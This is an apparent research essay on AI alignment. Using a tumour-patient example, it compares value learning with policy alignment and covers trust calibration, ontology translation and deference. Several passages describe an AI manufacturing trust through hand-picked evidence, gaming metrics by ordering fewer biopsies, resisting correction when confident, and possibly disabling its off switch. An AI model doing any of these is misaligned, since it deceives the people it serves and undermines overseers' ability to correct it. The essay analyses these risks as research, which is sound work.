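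People changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Someone whose evidence should take her from 60% to 80% would end up at around 70%. A patient like this would be too slow to accept a good predictor and too slow to abandon one that had become inaccurate.

Participants also carried their trust from task to task. Those whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. So a patient who has found an assistant excellent at correcting her letters may, without good reason, trust it a little more about tumours. Beliefs about accuracy were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output. The paper is less clear about self-confidence. According to its abstract, confidence independently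 reduced reliance, but according to its introduction, confidence didn't predict reliance after controlling for beliefs.

People can be wrong about a machine's choices as well as its accuracy. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, delay, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' own average choice than to the AI's. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. He, Shorrer and Xia found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems predicted better.

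GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may come closer to what people expect. But they think people will probably keep projecting their own choices onto the AI, because people with different tastes make different predictions about the same model, and those predictions can't all be right.

Their theoretical model implies that this tendency can lead people to delegate too much, and that someone with ordinary tastes can end up worse off than someone with unusual ones. A person's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and her ideal action. Suppose she would lose 2 by deciding alone, and the AI's choice is 2 units from her ideal, for a loss of 4. If she imagines that the AI shares half of her difference from the average person, she expects a loss of only 1 and delegates. Someone with more unusual tastes, 4 units from the AI's choice, makes the same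 assumption but expects a loss of 4, so she decides for herself and loses only 2.

Improving the AI can hurt people in a similar way. Take someone with average tastes who notices only half of the AI's bias. If the bias is 3 units, she expects to lose 2.25 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses 2. If the developers reduce the bias to 2 units, she expects to lose 1 by delegating, so she delegates and actually loses 4.

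The patient may therefore approve of the trusted-predictor rule partly because she overestimates how well the assistant understands her values. Her approval is evidence that she wants the arrangement, but only weak evidence that it will serve her. The assistant would do better to ask her what she thinks it would choose in specific cases, such as when the predictor gives a probability of 0.3, and compare her answers with what it would actually choose.

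### Manufactured trust

An assistant that measures the patient's trust can also change it. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who had raised the lottery case, pointed out this problem in the comments on *Policy Alignment*. He asked how a policy-aligned AI could outperform people at all. It might explain its plan to a person who would then approve it, but the explanation would have changed the person's beliefs, and policy alignment would become "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate".

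The assistant could manipulate the patient using only genuine cases. Of the 50 tumours in the record, 24 proved aggressive. If the assistant showed her 20 of those and 5 of the others, she would conclude that a report of 0.6 means a 0.8 chance that a tumour is aggressive. Sornwanee's model of debate assumes that people reason this way, treating each piece of evidence as if nobody had selected it. In that model, an AI can always find some evidence for whatever it claims.

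One defence is to judge the explanation by the beliefs she had before hearing it. If the assistant had told her in advance that it would pick the 25 cases that best supported the predictor, she would have known that their proportions meant little and would not have wanted to base her decision on them. If it had said that it would show her all 50 whatever they contained, she could have welcomed that as a source of information. Policy alignment already includes this defence, but the defence works best against tricks she can imagine. A much more capable assistant may find ways of influencing her that nobody has thought of.

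An assistant that tried to maximise her endorsement would look for such ways, which is why Demski rejects that goal in *Legitimate Deliberation*. He mentions a milder use of endorsement, called quantilising, in which the assistant would choose at random from, say, the best-rated tenth of ordinary explanations rather than find the one she would endorse most strongly. That makes it less likely to choose an explanation that succeeds only because of a flaw in her judgement. It doesn't help much if most ordinary explanations are already misleading.

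Demski's main answer is legitimacy, which depends largely on how people came to their opinions. Society already recognises this to some extent. For example, a contract someone signed while drunk may be unenforceable. He lists dozens of features that could make reasoning more legitimate. The assistant can check several of these in a predictor, such as whether its method has led people astray in many other cases, whether its reasoning survives attempts to disprove it, and whether anyone produced that reasoning to reach a particular conclusion.

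Demski also applies the idea to the AI's view of its own future. An AI that fully trusts whatever it will believe after people give it feedback has a reason to manipulate them into approving of the manipulation, since it would count their approval as proof that it had been right. Demski would train the AI to trust future feedback only if the feedback comes about legitimately. In the patient's case, the assistant would then give no weight to approval it had obtained with 25 hand-picked tumours, so it would gain nothing by picking them.

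The difficulty is then recognising manipulation, and Demski admits that a system that ruled out many methods of manipulation but missed some could easily be catastrophic. He hopes that if the system starts with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy, its errors will shrink over time. A commenter doubted this, because people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and improving each one could produce different results. A hospital could settle some cases with a rule, such as requiring the assistant to give the full count of 24 in 50, but a rule for how worried the assistant may sound when it does so would be harder to write.

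## Translating the person's values into the predictor's terms

The trusted-predictor rule makes sense only if the predictor's probabilities and the patient's utilities are about the same things. A predictor with an excellent record can still forecast something other than what she cares about. We have assumed that "aggressive" means the same thing to her and to the predictor. If it doesn't, the assistant has to translate her values into the predictor's terms.

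### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the fact that people care about how things are as well as how things look to them. The patient wants to be free of the tumour, and a faulty scan that showed no tumour wouldn't give her that.

But the tumour, like much of what she cares about, is a latent variable, which her model of the world includes to explain what she does observe, such as a scan or a pain. Her utilities can also depend on variables she will never think about, so an assistant can't list all the relevant variables by watching what she considers.

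The predictor's model differs from the person's and may not contain her variables. If the assistant uses her model, its forecasts may be poor, but if it uses the predictor's, her utility function may have nothing to apply to. Her concepts seem to her to point to real things. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, they point to in the world or in another model, and what it means for two concepts to correspond.

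Wentworth considered having the person rank the assistant's possible actions, but some actions may not fit into her model at all. Someone from a premodern society could not usefully rank plans that involve genetic engineering. A commenter suggested that an advanced AI would understand what people mean by their words. Wentworth replied that the AI might well contain the right concept, but its designers would still have to find it and build the AI's goal on it. Another commenter doubted that the AI would have the right concept. A person's idea of a fusion power generator may include safety features that an AI's more abstract idea leaves out.

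### Three cases

In the simplest case, the patient uses "aggressive" in the same sense as the predictor's labels. She means a tumour that will endanger her life if untreated, and the hospital trained the predictor on tumours that doctors had classified by that definition. Her four utilities therefore need no change, and with the predictor's probability of 0.6, operating has an expected utility of 74 and waiting has 52.

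Now suppose a better predictor has no single category for aggressive tumours. It distinguishes those that grow quickly but stay in one place from those that have already spread. An operation usually cures the first kind but does little for the second. Once a doctor has explained the difference, the patient gives these ratings:

| | Aggressive, stays in place | Aggressive, has spread | Not aggressive |
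|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Wait | 15 | 40 | 100 |

Her original ratings of 70 and 20 fit these figures if four in five aggressive tumours stay in place. But the new predictor gives her a probability of 0.1 for an aggressive tumour that stays in place, 0.5 for an aggressive one that has spread and 0.4 for one that is not aggressive. Operating then has an expected utility of 55 and waiting 61.5, so waiting is better. An assistant that kept her old category of "aggressive tumour" would wrongly choose to operate, because the total probability of an aggressive tumour is still 0.6.

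This resembles the earlier case in which her 70 contained a hidden belief about lasting pain, but there she already had the concept. She may never have heard of the two kinds of tumour, and if so, she has no ratings for them until someone explains them.

The last case is a version of Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose the patient believes that her late mother's ghost watches over her and would be upset by an operation, but the predictor's model contains no ghosts. Not upsetting the ghost is worth 5 points to her, in addition to the utilities she has already given.

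One can reply that if there are no ghosts, there is nobody to upset, so the 5 points disappear. In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski agrees that the simple version causes no trouble, so he imagines someone who explains most of her morality, including honesty and not murdering her relatives, in terms of keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep the values and drop the explanation, discard everything she had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values she would have held anyway. Even if an assistant could predict which she would do, she might not trust her first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

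### De Blanc's map between models

The problem is older than Wentworth's post. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model allows for. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how an agent's goal can lose its clear meaning when the agent replaces its ontology with a better one. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal. Kosoy has pointed out that Wentworth's problem is very similar, except that the translation is from a user to an AI rather than from an agent's old model to its new one.

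De Blanc mapped each state of the new model to the states of the old one that it most resembles, then applied the old utilities. A good map lets each model simulate the other, so that both make similar predictions about what the agent will observe after each action.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle position about equally to the two old middle positions. The goal translated correctly, with a utility of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for every other position. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The 0.5 is a reasonable guess, but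 nothing in the agent's original goal supports it.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it was not practical for large models. It also always returns the map with the smallest error, even when the person values something, such as a ghost, that has no counterpart in the predictor's model. The method has no way to signal that the translation has failed.

### Matching that can report an error

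In the comments on Wentworth's post, Demski doubted that there is a general way to find correspondences between models. Wentworth thought there probably is, provided that the method can report an error when it finds no match. He would accept such errors but not wrong matches. He expected few errors in practice, because he thought that different minds in the same environment tend to form the same concepts. For example, trees occur in many places, and examining one tells you something about others, so even an alien would have reason to notice the pattern.

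Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a match is certain to exist. Consider two samples from different parts of a tumour. Their theorem is about concepts that meet two conditions:

- Either sample alone is enough to determine the concept.
- Once you know the concept, one sample tells you nothing more about the other.

They call such a concept a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. You can measure it in any part of the container, and once you know it, learning the detailed state of one part gives you almost no further information about a distant part.

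By the theorem, if one party's concept is a natural latent, the other party can work it out from its own concepts, provided those concepts explain everything the two samples have in common. A natural latent can be determined from either sample alone, so it is part of what the samples have in common, and the other party's explanation must contain it. No weaker condition guarantees a match, because the other party might use one of the samples as its concept and could then recover only what that sample reveals.

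In our simplest case, "aggressive" comes close to meeting both conditions. The ghost does not, because we can't learn from any sample whether it is upset, so a matching method based on this theorem should report an error.

The split case is more awkward. If the difference between the two kinds of aggressive tumour is visible in every sample, "aggressive" meets the first condition but not the second, because signs of spreading in one sample make them more likely in the other. The predictor's finer categories still determine whether a tumour is aggressive, since every aggressive tumour is one kind or the other. A matching method would find a correct match and report 0.6, and the patient would have an operation that she wouldn't want if she knew the details. From the match, the assistant learns what her word refers to, but not whether she would still attach her utilities to that category after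 learning about the two kinds.

When the second condition fails, the predictor's model contains a distinction that hers lacks. That could be a warning, but most of these distinctions, like how a laboratory stained the samples, wouldn't matter to her.

A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the theorem assumes both parties make the same predictions about the samples, whereas the trusted-predictor rule matters only when the person and the predictor disagree about something. They might still agree on enough other things, and *Condensation and relevance* mentions the readings of scientific instruments as a possible starting point. But if a patient has no opinions about biopsies, the assistant has little agreement to start from.

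Near-agreement in predictions doesn't guarantee a translation either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a tiny probability. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information and the second's contains none. A later update to the post partly repairs this with a particular way of constructing the latents that limits how far they can differ, but the limit weakens as the number of variables grows.

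Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation leads to a similar result. In *Condensation*, Demski explains it with an information desk whose clerks must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. Keeping material that several topics share, such as differential equations, in its own notebook keeps the stack small. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same material nearly as well as possible, their notebooks will roughly correspond. But some material can't be organised that well, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

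*Research directions in condensation* also addresses splits. It says that if only one of two good descriptions keeps its concepts well separated, each of those concepts should match a set of concepts in the other. The patient's "aggressive" could match the predictor's two kinds. The survey's worked example uses sums of dice rolls, and the survey calls for less artificial examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, similarly argues that natural latents have too few concrete examples and that those examples are too loosely connected to the mathematics.

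### Letting the person decide what counts as a match

Demski's main objection was that nobody should impose a solution on the person. How to handle a mismatch depends on her preferences, as does the choice of whose probabilities to use. People already have experience with such mismatches, since they often revise their ideas about what exists and go on caring about things. Demski wanted an AI to learn how people think such revisions should go, which may differ from how they actually go.

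Wentworth conceded that no way of handling the cases where matching returns an error is obviously correct, and that the best solution would need the kind of philosophical work Demski had in mind. They still disagree, mainly about how many cases a general method can settle before anyone has to consult the person.

Demski's follow-up uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI's model includes all of those problems but has no variable for depression. Demski doesn't want the AI to fall back on the flawed human model, or to settle for convincing people that it has cured depression. He also thinks Wentworth's picture of translation between two languages is "close but not quite right", because there may be no good translation. In that case, the AI should fail gracefully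 rather than use the best translation available.

Demski's test for an AI's model is whether the person believes it tracks what she cares about. It isn't enough for the AI's estimate to agree with hers, because the AI could achieve that by misleading her. If it told the patient her tumour was harmless and she believed it, their estimates would agree.

This test is easy to apply when the concepts match, because the patient needs only to believe that the predictor is good at recognising what she calls aggressive tumours. In the split case, the test has the same gap as Wentworth's method. The predictor's 0.6 is an excellent estimate of whether the tumour is aggressive, but it still leads to the wrong operation. Demski also allows the AI to drop a concept like depression and restate people's values in new terms, if their own standards favour doing so. For the patient, this means explaining the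 two kinds of tumour and asking for new ratings, since patients can differ in ways that comparing the two models could not reveal. Another patient, who wanted every possible chance of a cure, might rate an operation on a tumour that has spread at 45 instead of 30. Operating would then be worth 62.5 to that patient, against 61.5 for waiting.

In the ghost example, Demski's approach lets the person choose among the three reactions. This respects her values, but it takes time and makes the result depend on how the assistant explains the problem. She may also be unable to understand the better model, and Demski's example assumes that humans can't. She could still trust an expert's estimates, as people trust psychiatrists, but she would find it harder to say how much she cares about distinctions she doesn't understand.

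### A common ontology

Kosoy starts from the idea that people are always learning, so their values have to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe, rather than depend on one finished model of the world.

Kosoy's formal model assigns utilities to the states of a fixed, loose description of the world. The description lists some possible states but only partly specifies how likely one is to follow another, so many different worlds fit it. Each hypothesis fills in the details with its own states and maps each one to a state of the loose description. The detailed state takes the utility of the state it maps to. The person can therefore change her mind about how the world works without losing her utility function.

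The results depend on what the loose description contains. If it includes "aggressive tumour" as a state, the simplest case works, but both kinds of aggressive tumour get the same utilities, so the assistant chooses to operate. If it instead describes how long she lives and how well she feels afterwards, the two kinds give those outcomes different probabilities, and the assistant would choose to wait without asking her anything new. This suggests expressing utilities in terms of what ultimately matters to the person, where she can, because later discoveries are less likely to split those concepts.

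The ghost is harder to include. If "the ghost is upset" is one of the loose states, it can go unused in a hypothesis without ghosts. The utility function is then defined, but whoever wrote the description has decided in advance that the patient's concern disappears with the ghost. If the description instead requires the ghost to be either upset or content, every state in a hypothesis without ghosts has to count as one or the other, and no observation could show that the classification was wrong. Kosoy lists as open the related question of what an agent can be sure of learning when it can't tell two hypotheses apart by observation.

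### Finding the concept inside a trained model

All these answers assume that the assistant can identify the predictor's concepts. If the predictor is a neural network, those concepts are unlabelled patterns of activity. Wentworth and Lorell see reasons for optimism, because current networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar ones.

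But recognising a concept may not be enough to find all of it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's activity down into separate features, using concepts the researchers already knew. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. An assistant that found a feature for "aggressive" might therefore have only part of the concept, and adjusting that feature could change other concepts too.

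Training data often presents one concept in several forms, such as the same fact in English and in Swahili, and *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) reports that a language model can represent these forms separately. A match that the assistant found using doctors' reports might therefore fail for the patient's own description of her symptoms, so the assistant should test the match on both before relying on it.

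It may sometimes be easier to teach the person a new concept than to translate into her old ones. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages lack words for many of the concepts that models use, and proposes creating new words for them. Doctors do much the same when they explain the two kinds of aggressive tumour. Teaching the patient a new concept would not help with the ghost, because she already has the concept and the predictor lacks it.

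### When the match fails

If the assistant finds no match, it should first check whether it needs one. When the predictor's probability is 0.6, operating leads by 22 points, so the ghost can't change the decision unless the patient gives it more weight than that. She gives it only 5 points, so the assistant can recommend the operation and tell her that it left the ghost out. If the probability were 0.3, operating would lead by only 1 point, and even a slight wish to respect her mother's memory could change the decision. The assistant would then need to ask her how many of the 5 points she would keep if there were no ghost.

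The assistant should also find out why something she values has no match in the predictor's terms. A predictor trained on scans has no variable for how her children will cope, but her children still exist, so the assistant should keep her values as they are and get forecasts about her children from another source. It should ask what she would want without something she values only if better and broader models also include nothing that corresponds to it.

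If she has no answer, the assistant should say that this part of her values has no translation and leave it as it is. Using the nearest available substitute could do harm. For example, the predictor could probably forecast whether she will believe that the ghost is content, but an assistant that used this forecast as the translation could gain 5 points by inventing a message from her mother.

For a split, the assistant can ask whether she would choose the same option for each kind of tumour. If she would operate on both, the split doesn't affect this choice. In our example, she would operate on a tumour that stays in place but wait if it has spread, so the assistant needs her separate ratings.

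### How an undetected failure would look

A failure may look like success if nobody notices it. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in some of those worlds, but only a few of the pictures show any sign of it, mostly news coverage of mass graves. The person ranks the worlds in those few pictures low but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The AI infers that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

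A milder version could happen in a hospital. Suppose its assistant is meant to reduce the number of dangerous tumours, and has matched "dangerous tumour" with "a report of a dangerous tumour". Ordering fewer biopsies would reduce such reports. Every figure the assistant tracks would improve, but deaths from cancer would not fall. To detect this, the hospital needs a measure that was not used in the translation.

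The usual check of the predictor's record would miss the split case, because the predictor's probabilities for "aggressive" could be perfectly calibrated. The problem would show up in how patients rated their results. The assistant expects an operation on an aggressive tumour to be worth 70, but if five in six of these tumours had already spread, patients with the ratings in the table would give it about 38 on average. Some of the gap might have other causes, since people's ratings can change after an illness, but a gap that large should lead the hospital to ask whether "aggressive" covers more than one thing.

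## Choosing an action when the person and the predictor disagree

Suppose the predictor has passed its checks, its definition of "aggressive" matches the patient's, and it gives a probability of 0.6. She hasn't heard this figure and still believes the probability is 0.2. The assistant could arrange the operation, leave things as she would, tell her the figure and let her choose, or postpone the decision until a further test settles the question.

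| What the assistant does | Expected utility at her 0.2 | Expected utility at the predictor's 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges the operation | 78 | 74 |
| Waits, as she would | 84 | 52 |
| Tells her, and she chooses | 78 if the report persuades her, 84 if not | 74 if the report persuades her, 52 if not |
| Gets a conclusive test first | 94, less the cost of the delay | 82, less the cost of the delay |

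### Telling her

If the patient would adopt the predictor's report as her own probability, she will choose the operation after hearing 0.6 and choose to wait after hearing 0.1. An assistant that used the same figures without telling her would make the same choices, so telling her achieves the whole gain from delegating, 88.4 against 84. Telling her can achieve more if she knows something the predictor doesn't. In the earlier example of the inherited trait, she would correct 0.6 to about 0.23 and wait, which is nearly 4 points better than the operation a silent assistant would choose.

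She doesn't have to believe the report completely, because her probability only has to rise from 0.2 to just above 2/7, about a fifth of the way to 0.6. People in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues moved about half as far as they should have. If she did the same, her probability would rise to 0.4 and she would still operate. Moving halfway would lead her to the wrong choice only if the report was between about 0.29 and 0.37, where the two options are so close that the mistake would lower her expected utility by at most 6 points.

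Advising also worked better than taking control in simulations where the assistant was unsure what the person wanted. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant advised simulated people, whose goals and biases it didn't know, on planning a day trip or managing a stock of products with unpredictable demand. It did significantly better than assistants that first asked about the person's goals and then made the decisions themselves. One likely reason is that people can reject advice when the assistant has misunderstood their goals. The advising assistant also did better when it inferred and allowed for the person's biases. However, simulated people may be more receptive to good advice than real people.

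A conclusive test, the last row of the table, improves the patient's prospects by 10 points over waiting if the probability is 0.2, and by 8 points over operating if it is 0.6. If the delay lowers her prospects by less than 8 points, the test is the better choice at both probabilities, and the assistant can recommend it without deciding whether the patient or the predictor is right. This option is ruled out if no such test exists or if the tumour may spread in the meantime.

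### Reasons to act without telling

So an assistant that acts silently needs a reason why telling her won't work, and the clearest is lack of time. A surgeon who finds the tumour during another operation can't wake the patient to discuss probabilities, so the assistant has to rely on what the patient said beforehand or would have said.

The lack of an explanation for a forecast is a weaker reason. Even if nobody can explain how the predictor got from her scan to 0.6, the assistant can still give her the figure and the predictor's record with similar tumours. She already relies on blood tests whose chemistry she couldn't explain. Telling her fails only if she can't understand what the forecast is about, or if the decision depends on more forecasts than she could consider.

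The reason most open to abuse is that the person would respond badly to the news. If the patient would dismiss the report and wait, she loses 22 points by the predictor's figure. But an assistant that judges her response by its own beliefs will always find that she has responded badly if she rejects its advice. Under the trusted-predictor rule, the assistant goes by what she would prefer. She may know that she panics in hospitals and ask in advance for somebody else to decide. If she expects to weigh the report sensibly, she has no reason to give up the choice. Whether an assistant should ever overrule her when she is wrong about that is a question about her right to decide badly.

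### The urgent plan

In the simplest of Demski's counterexamples to value learning, mentioned earlier, an AI's plan looks very good given the AI's beliefs but very bad given human beliefs, and nobody has time to test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan because it scores well on human values under the AI's probabilities, whereas a policy-aligned AI doesn't, because people wouldn't want it to.

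Demski granted that this situation might never arise. People want to be involved in big decisions about their future, so a value learner that understood this would presumably set up safeguards to prevent it. He still thought the policy-aligned AI does the right thing if the situation does arise. He also noted that a value learner can always resist people if it is confident enough that they are irrationally opposing a good plan. A policy-aligned AI could be just as confident and still accept correction, because it might think people would prefer that on principle, though he didn't claim it was guaranteed to think so.

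The argument is strong when people have no good evidence about how the AI performs in such disputes. A good overall record isn't enough. Suppose the AI's beliefs are badly wrong in 10 of 1,000 decisions, and people object strongly to its plan in 8 of those 10 and in 12 of the other 990. The AI is then right 99% of the time overall, but in only 12 of the 20 disputes, or 60%. If a plan gains 10 points when the AI is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, acting on it despite a strong objection is worthwhile only if the AI is right in more than about 91% of disputes.

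If the AI had been right in 98 of every 100 such disputes, though, people who knew this could sensibly want it to go ahead with the plan. Policy alignment would then recommend the plan too, even if it looked terrible to them at the time. Demski's verdict holds only if they would still object after taking the AI's confidence into account as evidence.

### The box and the forecast of the AI's choice

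His other cases involve Omega, a character from thought experiments in decision theory who can forecast what an agent will do. In one, Omega lets the AI take either all or half of the money in a box. Omega puts in $1,000 if it forecasts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. The AI starts with a database of mathematical proofs, one of which establishes exactly what Omega does.

A value learner knows from the proof how much is in the box, so it takes everything and gets $10. The person it serves doesn't know the proof. To her, the AI's choice and the amount in the box go together, so she expects $500 if the AI takes half and $10 if it takes all. She wants it to take half. (Demski's comment has the policy-aligned AI quite possibly taking all the money. Someone asked whether he meant half, which is what the argument requires.)

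A commenter objected that an AI with a proof of what Omega does has in effect already determined its own behaviour, so it has nothing left to choose. The commenter added that a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 if its starting knowledge did not include the proof. Demski answered that an AI with the proof might not recognise that the proof determines its own behaviour, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could know the forecast but not yet know what it will do, and so treat the two as unrelated. He agreed that removing the proof would help, but only if the AI keeps enough other knowledge to understand the situation. Removing too much makes an agent behave absurdly, and he concluded that the AI should assume as much as the human does.

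Demski illustrated the risk of assuming too little with an AI that starts from a very broad prior containing no information about our world. The AI might give more weight to another universe, where beings offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values here. People would not want the AI to accept unless they approved of such bargains themselves. Demski didn't think this particular bargain was likely, but he thought some strange universe might well outweigh ours in such a prior.

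The box is also awkward for the trusted-predictor rule. The person can be certain that the AI knows exactly how much money is there and still not want it to act on that knowledge, because Omega leaves $10 for an AI that does. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the decision is made. The exception doesn't affect the patient, because a hospital's forecast of her treatment doesn't make her tumour grow. It could matter in a negotiation, though, if the other side sets its offer by forecasting what her assistant will accept.

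### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $1,000, but only if it forecasts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = $495. After tails, paying just loses $10. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses by a fixed prior, so it pays anyway.

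Demski replaced the coin with a distant digit of pi, perhaps with "odd" for tails. The AI starts out knowing the first million digits, while the person knows fewer than a hundred. If the digit is odd, an AI that uses its own prior refuses to pay, because it never had any chance of winning. The person would want it to pay, because to her the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If Omega approached her instead, the AI might even try to stop her from taking part, as far as it could without violating her other values.

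Rohin Shah thought the AI should stop her, since it knows that she will lose money. Demski answered that the example won't convince people who think one shouldn't pay. For people who think one should, both they and Omega have to be uncertain about the digit, so the result can depend on whose prior the AI uses. Shah still found it strange that a person would refuse to pay if she knew the digit, but wouldn't want the AI to stop her if she only knew that the AI knew it.

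That is strange, and most people would probably want the AI's help. The example shows that the two rules can lead to different actions even when the AI's extra knowledge is certain and correct. It gives a reason to prefer the person's prior only to someone who already accepts that she should sometimes keep to a policy after learning that it will lose.

### The lottery ticket

Shah's own counterexample, the AI that knows the winning lottery numbers, doesn't depend on a strange forecaster. He would rather have the AI explain itself to its user, but supposed that it couldn't, perhaps because it had found the numbers by running a very complex simulation. Demski answered that the user should want the purchase only if she has reason to trust the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets.

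How much she needs to trust the AI depends on the stakes. Suppose a ticket costs $2, the prize is $1 million and each dollar is worth the same to her. She should want the AI to buy whenever it claims to know the numbers, as long as such claims are right more than once in 500,000. This low threshold may be why the purchase seems so obviously right. If the AI wanted to spend $600,000 of her savings on the same prize, its claims would have to be right more than 60% of the time. Demski's demand for grounds to trust the AI looks much more reasonable in that case.

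The AI can also tell her more than the case suggests. Even if it has no time to describe the simulation, it can usually say which ticket it wants to buy and how sure it is. It has to act alone only if she can't be reached before the draw, and then its permission to act comes from her earlier views about its reliability.

Shah suspected that Demski had shown only that optimising somebody's true utility function is hard. Demski accepted part of this. Nobody can see the consequences of an action in advance, so an agent has to maximise expected utility instead of utility itself, and expected utility is a poor substitute if the agent's prior is bad. Shah also doubted that probabilities and utilities are as inseparable as the Jeffrey-Bolker result suggests, because probabilities change with new information and idealised utilities don't. This difference supports the trusted-predictor rule's separation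 of the two, and the earlier test of asking the patient what she would choose at different odds relies on it. Shah is right that a winning ticket is worth buying, judged by the outcome. But somebody deciding which purchases to authorise can't tell beforehand which of the AI's claims will prove true, so Demski's answer is more useful to her.

### Acting on the AI's beliefs but asking when in doubt

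Another commenter said that, if forced to choose immediately, they would combine the rules by building an AI that optimises human utility using its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice "diverges too much" from what the person would approve. The commenter expected counterexamples to policy alignment to be easy to find too. Demski agreed, but thought they would be harder to find than counterexamples to value learning. He argued that if the person's probabilities and utilities are coherent, one can prove that a policy-aligned AI does what she would want.

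The commenter didn't say how to measure divergence. A natural measure is how much expected utility the person would lose, by her own probabilities, if the AI's choice replaced hers. For the patient at 0.2, that is 84 − 78 = 6 points. If she were at 0.05, waiting would be worth 96 to her and operating 79.5, so the loss would be 16.5. With a limit of 10, the assistant would ask the more confident patient, but would arrange surgery for the other without saying anything to her.

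The general pattern is sensible, because someone who is nearly indifferent has less reason to mind either choice. But hardly anyone would accept an unrequested operation because it was only 6 points worse than waiting. The limit has to depend on the kind of action as well as the score, so it can't be the same for surgery as for buying a $2 ticket.

Misreading the person can also keep the assistant from realising that it should ask. On the stoical reading of the patient from earlier, she already believes 0.6 and has different utilities. An assistant that adopts this reading would score waiting at 84 and operating at 78, the same as she does, and would find no disagreement to ask about. If the hopeful reading is correct, she loses 22 points by the predictor's figure. An assistant should therefore ask when it is unsure of her values as well as when it is sure that she would object.

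The hybrid rule is probably the best of these for ordinary decisions, where asking takes little effort and the person can answer. It doesn't help in the urgent case, because there is no time for an answer.

### When a machine gains by deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine has a reason of its own to ask. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure how much she values the action. Call that value U, with zero for being switched off. The robot's gain from deferring is

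E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the robot's expectation and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her.

Suppose an assistant thinks an operation has a 0.7 chance of being 20 points better for the patient than waiting and a 0.3 chance of being 30 points worse, depending on how she feels about surgery. If it arranges the operation without asking, the expected gain is 5 points. If it asks, and she knows her own feelings, she accepts only if the operation is better for her, so the expected gain is 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains whenever the action could be either good or bad.

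People make mistakes, and this reduces the gain. If the patient gave the wrong answer with probability ε in either case, asking would be worth 14 − 23ε, so the assistant should ask as long as she errs less than about 39% of the time. When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π is smooth, the gain has a neat form:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the real value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring when it is uncertain and her answers are informative. Deferring is worse in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

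Making machines as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot that doubts its estimates more than it should is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

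The result helps with uncertainty about values, but the disagreement here is about probabilities. A value learner that is certain of the patient's four utilities, and of the probability of 0.6, calculates that the operation is worth 22 points more than waiting. If it asks her, she will refuse because her own probability is 0.2. Her refusal is irrational by the machine's probability, and the paper proves that a machine certain of the value of its action does best to defer only if the human is rational. So the off-switch game gives such a machine no reason to defer in the case where she would most want to be asked.

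### Different information and different beliefs

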